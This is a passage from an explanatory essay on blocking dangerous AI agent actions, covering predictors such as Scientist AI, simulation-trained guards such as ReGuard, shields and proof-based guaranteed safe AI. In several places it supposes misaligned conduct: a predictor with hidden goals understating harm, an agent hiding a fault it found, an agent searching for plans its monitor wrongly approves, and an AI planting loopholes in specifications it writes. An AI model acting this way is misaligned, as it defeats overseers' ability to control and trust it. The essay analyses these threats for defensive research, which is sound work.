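AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a predictor of this kind, called Scientist AI. The predictor receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 5%.

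The predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. A direct measurement or a mathematical proof is recorded as a fact. Most other text is recorded as a claim, along with who made it and when. A 1935 brochure would teach the predictor only that a manufacturer called its gas harmless, leaving open whether it was. This is meant to stop the predictor from repeating what people believe, as the human simulator does in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

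To act as a blocker, the predictor estimates the probability of harm with and without an action, and blocks the action if it raises that probability too much. This assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for an agent running a power grid in a storm.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is very unlikely to give such a predictor hidden goals. A predictor with goals could seriously undermine a blocker by deliberately underestimating the harm of actions that served those goals. Even the goal of being right is risky, because the predictor could act to make its predictions come true, like the footballer in LawZero's example who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly.

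The argument has two main steps:

- Causing a complicated catastrophe would require many wrong answers that all support the same plan. Among all the predictors with a given level of error, very few make errors that fit together in this way.
- Training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. It rewards only agreement with the posterior probabilities calculated from a fixed set of data. Training therefore has no direct reason to favour the few dangerous predictors.

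Their theorem puts the two steps together:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor after training would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because it assumes that a limit *C* exists. The argument depends on both numbers being small, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either one in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not show that it is small.

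To illustrate how small *R* might be, they describe a chatbot that harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. If 1% of predictors would wrongly approve any one reply, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that would approve all 10,000 replies would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. That share would be far larger if the errors had a common cause. For example, a predictor that did not understand how dependence on a chatbot develops might approve most of the replies.

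The argument covers only hidden goals. It leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and agents built on top of the predictor. It also doesn't show whether the data contain enough information to recognise a danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

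These exclusions matter a great deal for a catastrophe blocker because the argument applies to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors, while the fleet update needs only one wrong estimate. Small risks can also add up, as with the shrinking medicine stock, and the paper has to assume that actions acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together.

The case for Scientist AI as a blocker is theoretical for now. The paper reports no experiments, and an experimental study listed in LawZero's *Research* pages tests something else, whether language models notice when someone disturbs their activations. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

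### Learning from simulated consequences

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a blocker that learns from consequences and tested it, though only in simulation. They borrowed its design from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines within safe limits. They first define a margin, which measures how far the current situation is from failure, such as a car's distance to the nearest obstacle or a shopping agent's budget minus the total in its cart.

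A positive margin doesn't mean that the situation is safe. A car 20 metres from a wall still has a positive margin, but if it needs 30 metres to stop and has no room to turn, it will crash. The blocker therefore learns to estimate a safety value:

*V* = max over policies of (min over time of the margin)

*V* is the closest the system will come to failure if it does everything possible to avoid it from now on. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. A blocker with access to this value can intervene at the last moment when failure can still be avoided, which may be long before the harm occurs.

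The same training also produces a fallback policy, which chooses the safest available action to replace a dangerous one. The blocker can then steer the car away from the wall instead of only rejecting the agent's command.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model this way and called it ReGuard. In their main test, a system reads a text description of a road with obstacles and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight.

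| Which system chose the actions | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A blocker that knew the exact state of the simulation | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| A model trained on that blocker's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard, trained on simulated consequences | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A model trained on an AI judge's opinion of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

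The AI judge in the fourth row represents an overseer who reacts to actions. Training on its judgments gave much worse results than training on consequences, because the judge could not tell which actions would end in a crash. This directly supports the approach's central idea, at least where a simulator can supply the consequences.

ReGuard still missed 44% of the actions from which its own fallback policy could not recover. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimated the policy's ability to recover.

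They also found that ReGuard raised the success rate of three agents of increasing size, although they had trained it from the smallest model and never retrained it for the others. A blocker that stopped the car at the first sign of danger had fewer failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation. Adding a fallback policy to that blocker helped little, because the blocker had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to recover.

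The other tests were more limited. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within the limit, the same number as GPT-4o. In a driving task, it gave spoken-style advice to a language model playing the driver. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%, or from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. But the researchers had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to persuade the driver.

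### Can a simulator cover an unfamiliar plan?

A simulator can reveal the consequences of a plan that nobody understands, as long as it models everything those consequences depend on. In July, engineers could run the fleet update through a simulated winter. If the simulator included outdoor temperature and the old software library in the cars, the simulated brakes would fail on the first cold day, even if nobody suspected the code.

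If the simulator left out temperature, or used a newer version of the library, the update would pass. Simulation therefore works best for plans that combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. It works badly for plans that depend on something the simulator's designers did not know about, which would have been a problem for an atmospheric model built in 1935. It also works badly for plans that depend on people. To test an agent's emails, a simulator would have to predict how each recipient would respond, and a language model playing a driver predicts human responses only crudely.

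Pandya and colleagues name two limitations, the lack of reliable simulators and the need to define failure before training. The driving task avoids both. Its physics is simple, and a larger agent has the same three steering choices as a smaller one, so greater ability doesn't give it new ways to crash. ReGuard's success with larger agents is therefore weak evidence that it would work on agents that can invent new kinds of plans.

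### Does the predictor have to match the agent?

The predictor's job is in some ways easier than the agent's. It can spend far longer on a plan than the agent did, and it only has to judge whether the plan is dangerous. If the agent makes an honest mistake, a predictor that is weaker overall can still catch it by knowing a relevant fact that the agent doesn't.

The predictor needs the agent's information. If the agent tested a brake sensor at −20 °C, found a fault and did not report it, even a perfect predictor might rate the fault as unlikely. Developers could give the predictor a complete record of what the agent has observed, but this becomes harder when the agent works across many companies' systems.

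An agent is more dangerous if it searches for harmful plans that the predictor will approve. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, their predictor will almost never be confident when the evidence doesn't justify it. But their argument covers only the questions the predictor normally receives, not adversarial ones such as this agent's plans.

A weaker predictor can reduce the risk from its own errors by being less certain about plans it can't assess well, provided it can identify those plans. Like default refusal, this sacrifices more of the agent's useful ideas as the gap in ability between the predictor and the agent widens.

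LawZero hopes to avoid the gap by making its predictor, Scientist AI, highly capable. Its designers argue that it could predict as well as a language model trained on the same data with the same computing power. An agent that relied on Scientist AI for its forecasts would then have much the same foresight as its blocker. But LawZero intends Scientist AI to guard other companies' agents first, and those companies will keep making their agents more capable.

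## Can a formal specification take the place of judgement?

A harm predictor may need to be almost as capable as the agent it monitors. A blocker could avoid this requirement by making the agent submit a mathematical proof with each action, showing that the action breaks no safety rule. A simple program would check the proof and stop any action without a valid one. The program would not need to be nearly as capable as the agent, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

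The safety rule is a formal specification, a mathematically precise statement of what must never happen. It would remove the need to understand the agent's action, but someone would still have to write the right rule.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. As Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of a conventional paper. The code is 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to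 read at one line per second without sleep.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they could be confident without following the argument. A file this long might cheat in several ways, and they and other volunteers checked for each one:

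- The code might prove a different theorem under the same name. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and found that they matched exactly.
- It might rely on an unproved assumption. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms.
- It might exploit a bug in the checker. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one, given the usual rules of set theory.
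- It might contain malicious code that interferes with the checking. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code.

One invalid step anywhere in the proof would have made the check fail. This is a major advantage over debate, where an overseer who samples ten claims out of 10,000 will probably miss a single false one. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

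The check establishes that Mathlib's formal statement is true, but only people can judge whether that statement means what Riemann meant. They could do this because the statement is short and uses concepts that mathematicians have agreed on for more than a century. Loeffler and Stoll had also reported it publicly in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

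A blocker could divide the work in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code, and not the agent or its proof.

Suppose the rule for the fleet update requires the brakes to reach full pressure within 0.2 seconds whenever the driver presses the pedal. The rule makes no exception for temperature, so a proof has to cover every temperature. The agent cannot prove that an update that disables the brakes below −15 °C meets the rule, so the blocker stops the update even if nobody has thought of cold weather.

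Blocking every action that the agent can't prove safe is still a kind of default refusal, so the halting problem doesn't rule it out. But this rule can allow actions that no person understands.

### How a shield works

In simple settings, a computer can work out every safe action in advance, without the agent having to prove anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls a blocker that works this way a shield. Its designers write a safety rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. The computer then finds all the situations from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of them.

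The example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to do so using the least heating energy. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Three of the four lines are:

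G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

G means "always" and X means "one second from now". The third line requires the valve to stay closed for two more seconds whenever it closes. The fourth line is the same rule for opening.

The computer treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst move that the model allows. It starts from the failures and works backwards. In whole litres, the safe levels are 1 to 99. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 2 litres might flow in, so the level must now be at most 97. If it has to stay closed for one more second, 1 litre might flow out, so the level must be at least 2. Repeating the step gives all the limits:

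| Seconds the valve must still stay as it is | Highest safe level if open | Lowest safe level if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 |

The shield therefore never lets the agent open the valve above 93 litres or close it below 4. If the agent tries to open it at 94 litres, the shield blocks the action, even though the tank could not overflow for another three seconds. Within these limits, the shield always has at least one safe action to fall back on.

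Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent will never break the rule if the model is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the action might lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

The shield has no information about the agent's goals, its reasoning or even the heater. It would impose the same limits on an agent trying to flood the building as on one trying to save energy, however intelligent the agent was. The tank's designers decided only that it must not overflow, and the computer calculated which valve actions to block. The designers may never have considered what happens if the valve opens at 94 litres. The shield is therefore a counterexample to the sceptics' first premise, that a blocker stops only what its overseer would judge catastrophic.

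A shield can also stop gradual harm, such as the decline of the medicine stock, if someone has thought to write a rule that sets a minimum.

The guarantee holds only as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. Suppose a plumber fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres per second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have taken in 9 litres and overflowed. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because the model rules out an inflow that fast.

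The size of a system also limits shielding. The game for the tank has 602 states, but a system with 300 on-off switches has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A shield only has to model the parts of the system that affect its rule, which helps when the rule is about a water level but helps less when almost anything in the system could cause a violation. Researchers have also extended shields to settings that involve chance, as in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), where the aim is a guarantee about the probability of staying safe.

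### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same idea to much more capable systems. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model predicts what an agent's output will do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification. The verifier can produce a proof that no violation will occur or a reliable upper limit on the probability of one.

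They argue that testing cannot give this assurance because testers may overlook a serious fault. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

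| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | People judge safety by intuition | Logical rules in which neural networks define some of the terms | A complete account of everything people might want in any situation |
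| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | Improvised tests | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

By this ranking, the blockers in today's coding agents have weak specifications. Claude Code's auto mode is at level 2 of 7 because a language model interprets its written rules. The water tank's specification is at level 3 because it is a hand-written rule for one limited property, but the tank's verifier is at level 9 on its own scale because the shield's guarantee is proved.

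Dalrymple and colleagues think only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 are strong enough. At level 8, the tests have not covered every possible situation, but the developers know how much is untested.

A perfect proof cannot make up for a doubtful model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a plan is safe for *n* steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

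(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an *ε* of one in a thousand, the guarantee is 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only 37% for one of 1,000 steps. A 99% guarantee over a million steps would require an *ε* of about one in 100 million.

### What researchers have demonstrated

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its director, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. These gatekeepers would have been catastrophe blockers based on proof.

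The programme has since moved away from that goal. ARIA (2025) cancelled the part that would have trained AI systems for this kind of work, because it expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. It also dropped a planned second round of projects in physical settings. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools that help AI agents write proofs.

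ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The containment work matters most for a blocker, because a proof that the agent cannot leave its sandbox would help keep it within a domain with known limits. But the projects are meant to find out whether such proofs are practical, and ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* leaves open whether AI-assisted proofs can secure industrial software fast enough to matter.

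The best existing demonstrations involve software with a precisely defined job. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used seL4, a small operating-system core that has been proved correct. According to Ammann, it withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have traditionally required far more work as systems grow, and ARIA hopes that AI will change that.

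Amazon's cloud business has verified Cedar, a language for stating who may do what in a computer system. According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then ran the model and the real code on the same inputs to check that they agreed. They needed the last step because the proof covers only the model, not the code that customers use.

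A blocker could use a language like this to enforce permissions. For example, it could guarantee that an agent without permission to open the payroll database never opens it. But the blocker could not determine whether giving an agent that permission was wise.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small experiment on a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what the network had learned into readable code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. They knew what to prove because addition has an exact definition, but nobody has such a definition for most of what a large language model does.

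The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive of these results, and it suggests that finding long proofs will not be the main obstacle. It is much weaker evidence about the world model or the specification, because a theorem about numbers needs no model of the world and mathematicians had already agreed on how to state it.

### Stating that nothing terrible may happen

A specification can list particular harms. A regulator in 1935 might have required that a refrigerant be neither toxic nor flammable. Both conditions are short and precise, and chlorofluorocarbons would have met them.

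A more general rule would forbid any action that causes many deaths. This covers harm to the ozone layer without mentioning it, but it requires a formal definition of causing a death. Dalrymple and colleagues note that researchers have proposed definitions of both causation and harm, and that neither is easy to formalise. The world model would also have to include how refrigerators can damage the ozone layer and so cause skin cancer, which no one knew in 1935. A more general specification therefore requires a world model that contains more knowledge.

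Developers could use a neural network to define words that are hard to define formally. A car's specification might state that the car must never drive into a person, and a trained classifier would decide what counts as a person. The verifier could then prove that the car avoids everything the classifier labels as a person. If the classifier fails to recognise someone in a wheelchair, the car may hit them even though the proof is valid. Safety therefore still depends on the judgement of overseers, in this case the people who labelled the classifier's training data.

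Developers could also specify something easier to measure than harm. This works until an agent optimises for that measure. For example, a rule might require the brakes to reach full pressure within 0.2 seconds of the driver pressing the pedal. An update that keeps the brakes fully on constantly would satisfy this rule, but it could cause a pile-up on a motorway. People would notice that loophole at once, but a longer rule may have loopholes that only the agent notices. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable against an agent that is good at planning.

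A safety specification has an advantage over a reward because an agent can fully satisfy a limit on harm, whereas it can always try to earn more reward. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications of this kind, so that an agent has no reason to keep optimizing once it has met them. This gives the agent less reason to look for flaws in the specification, although an agent that also has a task to finish may still benefit from finding them.

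### Modelling people

Most catastrophes involve people, whose behaviour is much harder to predict than a water level. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can instead include a range of things a person might do. The verifier then has to prove that the agent's action is safe for all of them.

Allowing for every action people could take works well when physics limits those actions. For example, a driving program's model can allow any pedestrian to step out at any moment, at any speed up to a sprint, without a theory of why pedestrians cross the road.

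The guarantee requires the car to drive cautiously. Suppose a pedestrian just ahead could be in front of the car within half a second, and hard braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. To be sure of stopping in time, the car can't be going faster than 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h. A car that slowed to this speed for everyone near the kerb would be safe but annoy its passengers. Developers could assume that adults on the pavement usually stay there, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

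Physics is of little use for predicting how a person will respond to an agent's email. If the verifier's model allows the recipient to do anything, she might respond by switching off the alarm system, so the verifier can never prove that an email is safe and the blocker stops them all. If the model assumes that she will do only what the email openly asks, the blocker allows emails that manipulate her into doing something else. A useful model would have to distinguish manipulative emails from harmless ones, which requires an understanding of persuasion that the agent may have but the model's designers may lack.

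Institutions are harder still, because their behaviour changes in response to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about traffic. A million miles of safe driving is good evidence only while other drivers behave as they did during the test, and those drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

### Harm through a channel the model leaves out

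Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Nobody can check this by examining the proof, because the proof covers only what the model includes.

Even computer hardware has caused such failures. A proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. But in some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change the contents of neighbouring rows. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on this kind of weakness and note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. These attacks worked even though the proofs were correct, because the proofs described an idealised computer.

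The proof may also describe a different system from the one in use. For example, an agent could prove that the fleet update works with the current version of the software library while the cars still run the old one. Ammann lists a related problem among the programme's open questions. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in use.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose starting with simple sensors and chips that come with proofs based on physics and reveal any tampering. Engineers would then combine these into larger verified systems. This could close many gaps, but only those inside the machine.

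### The critics and the replies

Critics accept that formal verification works on software but doubt that it can give guarantees about the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out certain errors in the design but could not prove that the rover would land safely.

Critics most often use biology as their example. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful the resulting molecules are. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. AI may shorten that considerably, but scientists would still need this knowledge before anyone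 could rely on a proof that the molecules stay within that limit.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues mainly that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 12 or 49. That prediction is precise enough if the agent's action is safe at every temperature below 50. The system can also compare sensor readings with the model while the agent is working, and switch control to a simple backup system if they don't match.

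Hatfield-Dodds objected in a comment that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can test whether it is. If the gauge in the water tank shows the level rising by 3 litres in a second, the model is wrong, and there may still be time to close the valve. But the monitor is useful only if the error shows up early. Measurements of the air around a refrigerator in 1935, for example, would have shown nothing unusual.

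Another reply is to choose narrower tasks. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, wrote in another comment on Ammann's post that he did not expect a computer to determine which DNA sequences are dangerous. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the DNA synthesis machine would come with a proof that it cannot make anything else. This is much more practical, because the proof is about a machine that people designed. But the board is now the overseer, and the machine cannot make any sequence the board hasn't approved, including one for a new medicine that only the agent understands.

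The critics' best point comes from Hatfield-Dodds, who complains that advocates use narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. A verified DNA machine would be valuable, but it would not make a general-purpose agent safe. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if companies used such agents only for tasks they could formally verify. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it would deal with every risk from AI.

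Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model it accurately. This is plausible, but the agent might be able to build that model when the blocker's developers cannot. The blocker needs a model that its developers have good reason to trust, and a dangerous agent is unlikely to share its own model honestly.

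### Who checks a specification written by AI?

AI can help with the hardest parts of this work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, find cases where two proposals disagree, and write world models as readable programs. But an agent that wants to cause harm could then put a loophole in the specification instead of hiding the harm in its plan, and every proof would still be valid.

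Suppose the car company asks an AI system to formalise the rule that no update may make a car unsafe, and receives 3,000 clauses. Reading them might be as hard as reading the update. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA's programme includes work on ways to help people audit both.

Comparing two specifications is one of the more promising ways to check them. The company could ask two AI systems to write one each, then have a computer search for a situation that one allows and the other forbids. It might find that one specification lets the brakes respond half a second late on ice. The overseer is good at judging outcomes once they are described to her, so she can decide whether that delay is acceptable without reading 3,000 clauses.

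The comparison cannot reveal a danger that both specifications leave out, which could easily happen if the two systems share a blind spot.

The company could also test the specification against every accident on record to check that it forbids them all. This is an easy way to find mistakes, but it only covers dangers that people already know about. The company should also settle the specification before the agent proposes anything, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, so that the agent can exploit only gaps that already exist.

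These checks make the overseer's work more manageable. She also has to do it only once for each specification instead of once for each action, which may be the greatest practical benefit of formal specifications. A company could reasonably have a large team spend a year on a rule that will govern a million updates, but a mistake in that rule would affect all of them.

### Where the specification is short and the model is reliable

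How much a proof is worth depends on the domain:

| Task | Specification | World model | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | One agreed statement | None needed | The theorem is true |
| Controlling access to files | A list of who may open what | The program and the computer it runs on | The agent can't open forbidden files, unless it can attack the hardware |
| Filling a water tank | Two limits and a rule about the valve | Simple physics | The tank won't overflow while the pump and gauge work as described |
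| Making DNA from an approved list | The list | The machine | The machine makes nothing else, though the list may contain a mistake |
| Updating the brakes of a fleet | Response times in all conditions | Good for the car, rough for drivers and roads | The brakes respond as specified if the model matches the cars |
| Releasing a new chemical | No serious harm to health or nature | Incomplete | Little beyond the harms that scientists can already model |
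| Negotiating by email | No manipulation or dangerous agreements | Poor | Almost nothing about what the recipients will do |

For tasks near the top of the table, a formal specification can replace the overseer's judgement of individual actions, however capable the agent is. The fleet update is an intermediate case. A proof would very likely have caught the cold-weather fault if the engineers had modelled the software actually in the cars.

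In the tasks at the bottom, the hard part is knowing what would be harmful and what would cause it, and a proof can't supply that knowledge. A company could still prove limits on the agent's means, for example that it sends at most twenty emails a day, only to people on a list, and never reaches the payment system, but it could not prove that the emails are harmless.
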